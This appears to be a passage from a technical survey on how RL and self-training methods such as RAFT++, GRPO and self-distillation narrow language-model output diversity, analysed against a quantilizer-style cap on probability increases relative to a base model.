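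On MATH500, the averaged Gemma did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers, and its lead grew with the number of answers. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint.

The method also helped a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after five epochs on 114,000 reasoning examples. The collapse was milder in this model. The variety of final answers fell, and pass@k rose more slowly but never dropped.

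Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to add variety, but it also makes wrong tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.5, the final Gemma checkpoint gave more varied solutions, but its average accuracy fell. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.6, and none matched the pass@k of the final averaged model. Averaging lowered both the mean error and its variation across questions, while raising the temperature reduced the variation but increased the mean error.

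Raising the temperature flattens the whole distribution, so it can't boost only the good alternatives that training suppressed. As an extreme example, suppose training leaves one good token with a probability of 99.89%, an equally good alternative with 0.1%, and 100 wrong tokens with one in a million each. At a temperature of 6.3, the first token is only three times as likely as the alternative, but the wrong tokens together have 89% of the probability, and each is almost 9,000 times as likely as before.

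Later work found the same limit. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) reports that raising the temperature often reduces how much of the true distribution a model covers. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model the same entropy as its training data, but the two distributions still differed and the text was of lower quality.

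Sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens did no better in Dang's tests. The best settings of three such methods reached a pass@2 of about 0.57 on GSM8K. A perfect procedure that tried each of the model's two most probable final answers once would have reached 0.76. The right answer was often among the model's most likely answers, but ordinary sampling missed it by repeating the first answer on the second attempt.

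### Higher pass@k doesn't establish the cap

The recovery of pass@k helps anyone who samples several answers, but it isn't evidence that the probability cap holds, because Dang and colleagues didn't compare the probabilities of whole solutions with their probabilities under the base model.

Breaking the cap can even increase pass@k. Raising a correct solution's probability from one in a million to 10% makes success more likely, but it multiplies that probability by 100,000, far above a cap of 100. If the solution has a drawback that the answer checker ignores, it still counts as a success in pass@k.

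Pass@k can also stay high after a severe collapse. Karouzos and colleagues found that all the Olmo 3 models they tested had a pass@16 of 94–97% on GSM8K, even though the fully trained models' 16 answers included only about 1.3 that differed in meaning.

Averaging weights doesn't impose a cap either. It gives no simple relation between the checkpoints' output probabilities and those of the averaged model, so a developer would have to measure the averaged model's probabilities. Averaging the two checkpoints' output probabilities instead would be easier to analyse, but would still leave each answer with at least half its probability under the late checkpoint. If the late checkpoint takes the damaging action in the running example 90% of the time, the averaged policy takes it at least 45% of the time, and the expected cost is at least 450, compared with the quantilizer's limit of 100.

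## Repeated training on a model's own correct answers: RAFT++ against GRPO

Dang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of worked solutions. A developer can instead sample several answers to each question from the model, fine-tune it on those that pass a check, and repeat the process with the updated model. Researchers call this loop RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It resembles BOND's repeated rounds, except that the score only separates right answers from wrong ones.

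If a model fitted its accepted answers exactly, one round of training would make it a quantilizer with q = G, where G is the base model's chance of answering correctly. All its answers would then pass the check, so a second round would change nothing. If variety among correct answers keeps falling in later rounds, the cause must be finite samples or imperfect fitting.

### RAFT++ and GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this loop with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, which has about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked every answer right (a reward of 1) or wrong (−1).

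RAFT++, the improved loop, takes several training steps on each batch of answers, so after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. To correct for this, RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It stops rewarding further increases once that ratio passes a limit, normally 1.2. The limit applies separately to each batch, so it slows each change but doesn't cap how far a token's probability can rise above its value in the base model.

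GRPO gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is three times the size of each wrong answer's negative advantage. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

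The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests, with 16 attempts per problem. Reinforce here is the basic policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1.

| Method | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably around iteration 100 and later fell behind, finishing only 0.2 and 0.8 points lower. Its entropy dropped much faster than GRPO's in both models, and its KL from the initial model rose faster early in training. The slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of exploration, since a model with low entropy rarely generates a different line of reasoning.

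A change to the clipping limit supports this explanation. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 for the LLaMA model kept entropy steadier and improved accuracy late in training, compared with ordinary RAFT++. The limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens (a token at 90% probability can't grow by 20% anyway), so a higher limit gives rare but successful choices more room to grow. Removing the limit altogether made performance worse than plain RAFT's.

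Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats Reinforce. The largest gain came from dropping questions on which all four answers were wrong. Training on those questions lowers the probability of the model's answers without reinforcing a correct one. Dropping questions with four right answers helped little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej drops both kinds of question and does about as well as GRPO. These results don't explain GRPO's lead over RAFT++, because RAFT++ doesn't train on wrong answers.

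### What the failures add

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated how a small change to one token's logit affects entropy. If the logit rises by ε, the token's probability is p and the current entropy is H, then

change in entropy ≈ −ε · p · (H + ln p).

The sign depends on whether p is above or below e^(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the effective number is about 2.2, so the threshold is about 45%. Rewarding the 70% token lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy. The effects are reversed for the other two tokens.

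A model mostly samples its likely tokens, so training that rewards only correct answers tends to reinforce tokens above the threshold, which lowers entropy. Penalising likely tokens in wrong answers raises it. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern on Qwen2.5 models. In correct answers, entropy fell when they trained only on tokens above the threshold and rose when they trained only on tokens below it. In wrong answers, both effects were reversed.

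This can't be the whole explanation, because penalising failures also affects the correct answers indirectly. For any one question, the average direction of a single step on fresh samples is the same whether right and wrong answers earn 1 and 0 or 0 and −1, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that average. In Dang's bandit, the good actions have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and the bad one has 20%. A trainer that only penalises the bad action raises the good actions' logits by 0.12η and 0.04η on average, exactly as much as a trainer that only rewards good ones, so learning from failures still favours the likelier good answer.

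When all four sampled answers to a question are correct, RAFT++ still makes those four more likely and other correct answers less likely, whereas GRPO does not update the model. As accuracy improves, such questions make up a growing share of RAFT++'s training. In Dang's bandit, chance differences in which correct answers were sampled drove the collapse once wrong answers had become rare. This difference between the methods probably explains part of the gap in entropy, although Xiong and colleagues did not test it separately.

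### The preregistered comparison of 2026

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested whether fine-tuning on correct answers could match GRPO when both methods used the same questions and checker. Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training began. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting puzzle. Each problem starts with a range of integers, which the model must filter and transform in several steps to find a single number, such as the median.

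The training sets had at most 100 problems. For the fine-tuning method, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per problem from the base model once and trained on the correct ones, choosing the settings from a search of 27 runs. For GRPO, Chaudhry used one published recipe without searching over settings and drew new answers from the current model at each of 300 steps. Another version of fine-tuning ran three rounds, with new answers drawn from the updated model before the second and third. For the table, Chaudhry trained on the 73 problems that the base model solved sometimes but not always, then measured accuracy on 300 new problems and pass@k on the first 100 of them.

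| Method | Accuracy, single best guess | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning, one round | 66.9% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuning, three rounds | 70.1% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 92.7% | 96.7% |

GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than one round of fine-tuning, and 8.4 and 9.2 points higher after training on two other sets of problems. Three rounds of fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry added the three-round version after seeing the first test results. Running the same model on another machine could shift accuracy by 2.3 points, which is not much less than the gain from the extra rounds. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences between the methods, including learning from failures, 300 refreshes of the samples instead of three, a higher learning rate and more sampled answers.

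Chaudhry's result is compatible with the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found. Their loop resampled at every iteration and drew on hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry's result suggests that training only on correct answers works less well when there are few problems and the samples are stale.

Chaudhry did not measure entropy, and pass@64 is a poor substitute here because the base model already solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts. No trained model solved more, and the differences are within the uncertainty of a test this small. Chaudhry cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which training that only rewarded correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k, while training that only penalised wrong answers often matched GRPO.

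The runs show how many groups GRPO doesn't learn from late in training. On the mixed-difficulty set, the share of groups in which all eight answers earned the same reward rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. Some of those groups were entirely wrong, but the rest were entirely correct, and a trainer that uses only correct answers would have kept reinforcing them.

### Easy routes and hard routes

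Filtering also shifts the training data towards easy problems. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 (about 7%) of the 7,961 correct answers used for training. A similar imbalance can arise among the ways of solving one type of problem.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models this as a Markov chain, in which each step of reasoning depends only on the step before. An easy route from question to answer uses only likely steps, while a hard route includes at least one rare step. Both can be valid, but the easy route is correct for more questions of the same type. In one of the paper's examples, comparing digits from left to right is enough to order two simple decimals, but comparing two sums requires calculation.

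The policy in this model depends on a question's type but not its details, so it can't use the hard route only for the questions that need it. The easy route earns more reward on average, and each update widens the gap in probability between the two. Bu and colleagues prove that training eventually pushes the probability of every hard route below any chosen level, after which the model fails on questions that only a hard route can solve.

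The theorem covers RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO (an older and more complex relative of GRPO) and GRPO without a KL penalty, so learning from failures doesn't prevent this bias. Bu and colleagues argue that RAFT widens the gap faster because its gradient contains an extra factor, but that factor appears only if the trainer differentiates through the sampling of the answers. The version of RAFT that Xiong and colleagues describe fine-tunes on samples that are already fixed, so its average step is the same as REINFORCE's with rewards of 1 and 0.

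In their simulation, which has two possible states at each of four stages, RAFT and REINFORCE gave similar results. The base model took the easy route in 21.7% of attempts and a valid hard route in 8.1%, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. After training, the figures were 95.2% and 2.3% with RAFT, and 94.3% and 3.4% with REINFORCE. GRPO with a KL penalty reached 46.5% and 16.3%, which almost preserves the original ratio, but 37% of its attempts still followed an invalid route. Discarding any sampled route that was already likely gave similar figures.

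This bias consistently favors the easy route, because that route scores better on average. Repeated rounds can also remove variety among answers that are equally good in every respect.

### Diversity lost to sampling luck

Suppose the model is simply a table of probabilities and every answer passes the check. In each round the trainer draws n answers and replaces the table with their observed frequencies. Let diversity D be the chance that two independent draws from the table differ:

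D = 1 − Σ p(a)².

Two draws from the new table both come from the n sampled answers. With probability 1/n they pick the same sample, so they can't differ. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which are independent draws from the old table and differ with probability D. The expected diversity after one round is therefore (1 − 1/n) · D, and after t rounds

expected D_t = D_0 · (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 10, each round removes a tenth of the remaining diversity, so about a tenth of the original is left after 22 rounds (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). With n = 1,000, the same loss takes about 2,300 rounds. Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that this process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model in population genetics, which describes how gene variants disappear from a small population by chance.

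The formula gives an average over many possible runs, and a single run declines less smoothly. If two answers start at 50% each and n = 10, one of them has reached 100% in most runs by round 22.

Random sampling favours no answer, so an answer's expected share in any later round equals its starting share. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that the shares converge, and that with a fixed sample size they do so after a finite, random number of rounds. One answer then has a share of 1 and the rest have 0. An answer's expected final share is therefore its chance of taking over, so that chance equals its starting share.

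If the table starts as the ten-action quantilizer from the running example, it ends up always choosing the damaging action in 10% of runs. The average cost over all runs is still 100, but in those runs it is 1,000 on every use.

The relevant n is the number of accepted answers to one question, which can be small even when the batch is large. Xiong and colleagues drew four answers per question, and a table refitted to four answers would lose a quarter of its diversity each round. A real network changes far less in one iteration, and what it learns from one question affects its answers to others, so the formula can't predict how fast the network would collapse.

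Gilestro measured how trained networks depart from the formula. Two kinds of sequence generator collapsed more slowly than the table would, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training samples. An image generator trained on handwritten digits collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen rounds. The slower collapse is only partly reassuring for a quantilizer, because the unseen items that get probability can be ones that were rejected.

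Adding fresh samples from the original distribution stops the decline in diversity. If each round adds m of them to a much larger number of the model's own samples, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One fresh sample per round preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, regardless of their share of the training set. Rare answers need more fresh samples. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 10,000 per round to have a good chance of appearing.

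For a distilled quantilizer, the fresh samples would have to come from the exact sampler. With q = 0.01, ten samples require about a thousand draws from the base model per question in each round, so preserving diversity this way loses much of the reduction in sampling that motivated distillation.

### Selection without luck

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removes the effect of chance by assuming unlimited samples and a perfect learner. Its motivating example is image generation, where services such as Midjourney offer four pictures per request, users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in datasets that later models train on.

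In their setup, each round draws K outputs from the current model and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. The next model matches the distribution of the picks exactly. As with best-of-n, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so t rounds can multiply it by at most K^t.

When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output a by exp(r(a)) and renormalizes. After t rounds, the model's probability of a is proportional to γ(a) · exp(t · r(a)). This is the target policy of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, so each additional round weakens the effective penalty. In the running example, the expected cost is 230 after ten rounds (β = 0.1) and 943 after fifty (β = 0.02).

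Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K ≥ 2, the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, which keep their original proportions. With a pass-or-fail reward, this limit is again the quantilizer with q = G, so selection alone does not reduce randomness among correct answers. With a graded reward, the limit keeps only the outputs that tie for the top score, even if others score almost as high.

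In each round of selection, the average of e^r rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. Progress towards the limit is therefore fast while outputs differ in reward and slows as their rewards become equal.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and was retrained on a selected 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In a second experiment the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal.

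Random variation in sampling can't account for these results. Chance alone would remove only about 0.4% of a table's diversity over ten rounds of refitting to 2,500 samples. Three independent runs of the confidence experiment also gave similar class proportions, whereas chance would have made different classes more common in different runs. The same two checks would help diagnose a language model whose outputs have narrowed. Larger samples slow a collapse caused by chance but not one caused by selection, and repeated training runs show whether the same answers become dominant each time.

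### Mixing in the original data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied what happens when each round's training data combine curated outputs with samples from the original distribution. Let s be the curated share, and suppose no output has so far risen to more than c times its original probability. After the next round, the ratio is at most

(1 − s) + s · K · c,

because selection can multiply the current probability by K, but only in the curated part of the data. If s is below 1/K, this never exceeds c when

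c = (1 − s)/(1 − sK).

This cap on probability holds for any number of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on KL, but their proof establishes this stronger result. With K = 4, the cap is 1.5 times the original probability when 10% of the data are curated, 4 times at 20% and 19 times at 24%. From 25% upwards, the argument gives no cap. At 20%, the damaging action in the running example could never exceed a probability of 0.4%, so its expected cost would be at most 4.

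The average reward still rises above its starting level, though the tight limit on curated data keeps selection weak. The proof assumes only that each pick comes from K candidates and that each new model fits its training data exactly, so the cap holds for any reward.

The experiments used far more curated data than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, a third of the data were curated. The curated set kept 2,500 of 50,000 images, which suggests that each was chosen from about 20, and in that case the theorem requires a curated share below 5%. Class proportions still stayed roughly even, and the reward rose before levelling off. In a simpler test with eight clusters of points, the model collapsed to one cluster when trained only on curated samples. When trained on equal parts curated and original data, it stayed stable and put more weight on the favoured cluster.

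Real data protect the model less when someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with attackers who distort the choices, and found that a limited amount of real data did not defend the model. This is compatible with the cap, which limits how far probabilities can move but not in which direction.

Users' tastes may also shift in response to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses that case and identifies a collapse of diversity as one risk. It proposes an algorithm that steers where the process settles by choosing the original data and their share of the mixture, and tests it on image generators and on GPT-2 trained on news articles.

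## Self-distillation from sampled correct answers: the graph path-finding experiment

GRPO scores each answer only as right or wrong, so every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty, even if only one step was at fault. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposed a way to get a separate signal for every token without a stronger model. The model that wrote the answers also acts as the teacher, with one of its own correct answers included in its prompt.

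Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found that models trained by self-distillation from sampled correct answers usually match or beat GRPO-trained models on a single attempt but gain much less from further attempts (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*).

### How a model teaches itself

The student writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. The trainer puts one of the correct answers, the demonstration, into a second prompt alongside the question. The teacher is the model given this second prompt, with weights that are a slowly moving average of the student's. It generates no text. At each token of each of the student's answers, the trainer moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's prompt doesn't include the demonstration, so the student has to learn to produce without it what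 the model would produce with it.

Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on science questions and tool use. It averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO, and its answers were up to 11 times shorter.

### Why the optimal student favours answers like the demonstration

Nicolicioiu and colleagues worked out which policy is optimal for this kind of training. They assume that the teacher's weights stay fixed at the base model's, that training minimises reverse KL, and that a penalty of strength β holds the student near the base model. Let γ(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, and γ(y|d) its probability when the prompt also contains demonstration d. Let S(y) be the average of ln[γ(y|d)/γ(y)] over the demonstrations, so that S is positive if reading correct answers tends to make y more likely. Minimising the loss then turns out to be the same as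 reinforcement learning with S as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1 + β. The optimal student is

π*(y) = γ(y) · exp(S(y)/(1 + β)) / Z.

S can differ between correct answers, unlike a right-or-wrong reward, so the proportions of those answers can change. A demonstration helps similar answers most, and most demonstrations are common answers.

Suppose the base model solves a question by algebra 40% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. Algebra then supplies 80% of the demonstrations. Suppose also that a demonstration doubles the probability of its own method and leaves the probability of the other correct method unchanged. S is then 0.8 × ln 2 for algebra and 0.2 × ln 2 for geometry. The base model uses algebra four times as often as geometry, while the optimal student uses algebra 6.1 times as often as geometry with no penalty, 4.9 times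 as often at β = 1 and 4.2 times as often at β = 10.

A stronger penalty reduces the shift but never fully removes it. Geometry would keep its share only if a geometric demonstration made geometry 16 times as likely, which is impossible because geometry starts at 10%. The formula doesn't guarantee that common answers gain, because a model could respond more strongly to unusual demonstrations. But the rarer a method is, the stronger that response would have to be.

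Unlike a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty, the formula also puts no cap on how much an answer's probability can rise. The rise depends on how strongly the model responds to its input, which the objective doesn't limit.

### The simulation with 100 actions

In practice the teacher changes with the student, so when the student shifts towards the common method, the next teacher does too. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show this effect in a simulation with 100 actions arranged in a line and divided into quarters. Only actions in the first and third quarters earn a reward. The base distribution has a peak in each quarter and slightly favours one of the two rewarded quarters.

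The teacher is the student's distribution multiplied by a bell curve centred on a rewarded action drawn from the student, then rescaled. This imitates the effect of reading a demonstration. GRPO kept both rewarded regions whenever it had a KL penalty, while self-distillation collapsed onto the favoured region at every penalty strength tested.

A simpler version with only the two rewarded regions shows how the loop works. Suppose the favoured region starts with 55% of the probability, and each demonstration multiplies the teacher's odds on the demonstrated region by ten. More demonstrations come from the favoured region, so fitting the student to the teachers raises that region's share to 61%. The next demonstrations are sampled from the updated student, which raises the share to 71%, and the next three rounds raise it to 87%, 97% and 99.7%.

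With a KL penalty towards the base distribution, the share settles at 87% for β = 1 and at 56% for β = 10. The bell curve in the simulation is probably far more selective than a factor of ten, because the two regions lie 50 actions apart. If its standard deviation were five actions, the factor would be e^50, and the favoured region would end with a 99.4% share even at β = 10. Limiting that share to 57% would take a β of about 100. An ordinary penalty may well be too weak when demonstrations have a strong effect, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues' claim that no level of KL regularisation undoes the loop can't be true of an unlimited β, which would keep the student at the base distribution.

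### Paths through birds and fruit

The main experiment uses a task whose alternative solutions are easy to count. Each prompt describes a graph as a list of named nodes and the links between them. Four chains lead out from a start node. Each chain consists of one kind of thing, such as birds, fish or fruit, and ends in a shape. Two of the chains end in a shape with the target's name, for example "triangle", and the model must list the nodes on a path from the start to either one. If the bird and fruit chains both end in a triangle, a path through either is correct and earns the same reward.

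In the training graphs, some valid paths have 11 nodes and others have 15. The shorter paths are easier to find, so a model can do well by learning to find only those. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs for 1,000 steps, using four answers to each of 16 graphs per step. They compared self-distillation with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that gives a bonus to answers whose concepts differ from those in the other three. They included a KL penalty in all three methods and ran each method three times.

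The experiment used three sets of test graphs. One resembled the training graphs, and another had only paths of 20 nodes. In the third and hardest set, every path had 11 nodes, but a missing link cut off one of the two targets, which left fewer valid routes.

Self-distillation did well on single attempts at ordinary graphs and had the best single-attempt score on the larger ones. Its scores improved little with more attempts, and it failed almost completely on the graphs with missing links. It also used the fewest different concepts across 64 answers to the same graph. Plain GRPO ranked fairly low in number of concepts too, and the bonus raised its number considerably. Models of other sizes gave similar results.

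Nicolicioiu and colleagues conclude from the failure that the model had relied only on the easy routes. The model may also have failed partly because it had lost the habit of reconsidering, which it needs when it reaches a missing link. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, describes studies in which a teacher with the answer in its prompt gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student then loses this habit. The count of concepts on ordinary graphs is better evidence of lost variety, because those graphs have no missing links.

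### Varied demonstrations did not help

The collapse also occurred when the demonstrations came from other models, which suggests that the loop between student and demonstrations was not its only cause. Nicolicioiu and colleagues took correct paths written by models trained with the diversity bonus, assembled them into sets ranging from fairly uniform to highly varied, and trained a student on each set. All the students did well on ordinary graphs, but they used few concepts and did poorly on the hardest graphs, however varied their demonstrations were.

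The sampling loop therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the algebra example, if the two methods supplied equally many demonstrations and responded to them equally, S would be the same for both and the four-to-one ratio would not change. Some of the narrowing probably comes from the teacher's biases, which persist whatever demonstration it is given, and some from the mode-seeking effect of reverse KL. Robert and Qader cite the paper to support using demonstrations that are diverse as well as correct, but in this experiment diverse demonstrations were not enough to prevent the narrowing.

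### The science questions and a misread comparison

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. They followed Hübotter and colleagues' settings, with eight answers per question in training and 16 in testing. One version of self-distillation used a single demonstration for each attempt. Another averaged the losses from three teachers, each given a different correct answer. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three runs.

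| Training method | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo 3 7B, pass@1 | Olmo 3 7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation, one teacher | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Self-distillation, three teachers | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Going from one attempt to 16 added 11.7 points to GRPO's score with Qwen and 22.0 with Olmo, but only 5 to 7 points to the scores of the self-distilled models. The difference was largest for Olmo in biology, where GRPO rose from 50.2% to 80.9% and self-distillation with one teacher rose from 53.4% to 56.4%. In materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo models led GRPO on both measures.

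The Qwen result compares two models trained from the same Qwen3-8B with different methods. The table shows that the model trained with GRPO scored 71.9 on pass@1 and 83.6 on pass@16, while the model trained with three teachers scored 73.4 and 78.5. Robert and Qader report these differences as a change over time, in which self-distillation raised pass@1 while pass@16 fell.

The untrained model averaged about 47.5% on single attempts at the same four subjects in Hübotter and colleagues' tests, so both methods improved it by roughly 25 points. The 5.1-point gap is evidence that self-distillation leaves a model narrower than GRPO does. It isn't evidence that self-distillation reduced the number of questions the model could solve in 16 attempts, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues' table has no pass@16 for the untrained model. The difference in pass@1 is small enough to be due to variation between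 runs.

Pass@16 is a generous measure for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's lead may come from choosing different options across attempts rather than from having more ways to reason.

### Where the measures of variety disagree

Lee, Kim and colleagues studied maths problems that people can solve in several ways and found a case where pass@k and variety of strategy moved in opposite directions. The table lists this case alongside the comparisons from Nicolicioiu and colleagues.

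| Comparison | Token entropy | Pass@k | Variety of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs: self-distillation against GRPO | Lower | Flatter as k grows | Lower |
| Graphs: GRPO with the bonus against plain GRPO | About the same | Higher on the hardest graphs | Higher |
| Science: self-distillation against GRPO | Higher | Lower at k = 16 | – |
| Maths: GRPO against the untrained model | – | Higher at k = 32 | Lower |

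In the science result, the model with the higher token entropy had the lower pass@16, so token entropy can mislead anyone who monitors it. The training settings may explain this result. They included a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, a slowly changing teacher, and a loss that covers the student's 100 most likely tokens and pools the rest. Zucchet and Linderman's self-distilled model avoided entropy collapse with these same default settings, and pooling more of the tokens raised its entropy further.

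Such settings may preserve entropy in the wording rather than in the reasoning. Suppose one model always takes the bird route but chooses evenly between two wordings at 100 of its 500 tokens. Another chooses evenly between the bird and fruit routes but never varies its wording. The first model has 100 times the average token entropy of the second, but uses only one strategy.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model's token entropy can also stay high because the model spreads probability over plausible tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. Measuring the entropy of whole answers doesn't solve this, because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, and a high-entropy distribution may put most of its probability on wrong answers.

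For the maths comparison in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to sort correct solutions by approach. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO raised pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. For the 7-billion-parameter version, pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7% and the average number of approaches fell from 1.96 to 1.76. They measured pass@32 on olympiad problems and counted approaches on 150 problems from MATH, so the two trends come from different problems.

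Measures of textual similarity were unreliable too. They rated lightly reworded solutions with the same approach as more different than solutions with different approaches. Using a model as a judge to count approaches works better, but only while training doesn't reward the count. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for variety as measured by another judge, the number of approaches fell by 18% by that judge's count, but by 38% by the count of GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training.

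### Small changes per token and the cap on whole answers

None of these measures shows how far an answer's probability has risen above its base probability. Suppose training makes every token of a 500-token answer 1.05 times as likely, say from 80% to 84%. If each token had only one alternative, the effective number of options at each step would fall from 1.65 to 1.55, which is easy to overlook on a training chart. But the whole answer would become 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10, times as likely. Capping the whole answer's increase at a factor of 100 would allow an average rise of only 0.9% per token.

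Averaging over contexts can also hide large changes. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a small total KL does not limit the largest divergence at any single token. Their proof uses two models that agree everywhere except in one context, where the KL is 1. As that context becomes rarer, the total KL approaches zero, but the KL in that context remains 1.

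Some training methods do compare whole answers, but they adjust the comparison for length. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) limits how far an answer's probability can move from its probability under the policy that generated it. Without the length adjustment, changes to a few tokens could make the ratio of these probabilities fluctuate dramatically. After the adjustment, the answer that has become 40 billion times as likely has a ratio of 1.05. This helps stabilise training, but the cap applies to the unadjusted ratio, measured against the base model.

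A developer can calculate that ratio for any answer by running both models over the text and adding up the differences in log probability. The total in the example is 24.4, while a cap of 100 allows at most 4.6. Checking many of the student's answers this way can prove that the student breaks the cap, but not that it stays within it, because the worst answer may not be in the sample.

A huge probability ratio for one exact text can be harmless because the text may still be very unlikely. Raising the per-token probability from 80% to 84% raises the probability of the 500-token answer from about 3 × 10^-49 to only about 10^-38. The danger is that many differently worded answers with the same harmful effect become more likely together. If harm depends only on the strategy, the cost bound holds as long as no strategy's total probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. For example, if the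 base model takes a certain route in 1% of its answers and the student takes it in 60%, the ratio is 60, which exceeds a cap of 10 but not a cap of 100.

Developers can estimate such ratios by sampling from both models and sorting the answers, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues did with concepts and Lee and colleagues with approaches. This works only for fairly common strategies, because one that the base model uses once in a million answers will seldom appear in its sample. Sorting also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee, which covers even harms that nobody has thought of. A limit on each strategy covers only harms that are the same for every answer in the group. For example, two paths through the birds may count as one strategy but differ in a way that matters.

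## Training objectives designed to keep many good answers

Several groups have tried to prevent collapse by changing the training objective so that even a perfectly trained model would spread its probability over many good answers. They start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = γ(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, which concentrates when the score is graded and β is small. If two answers are equally likely under γ and score 0.90 and 0.95, then at β = 0.005 the optimal policy makes the better one e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A developer who regards both answers as good can give them the same reward, which keeps them equally likely at every β.

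### Rewarding answers for clearing a threshold

Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer whose proxy score is in the top fraction q of the base distribution, and 0 for any other answer. The optimal policy then multiplies the base probability of every accepted answer by the same factor,

e^(1/β) / (1 − q + q · e^(1/β)).

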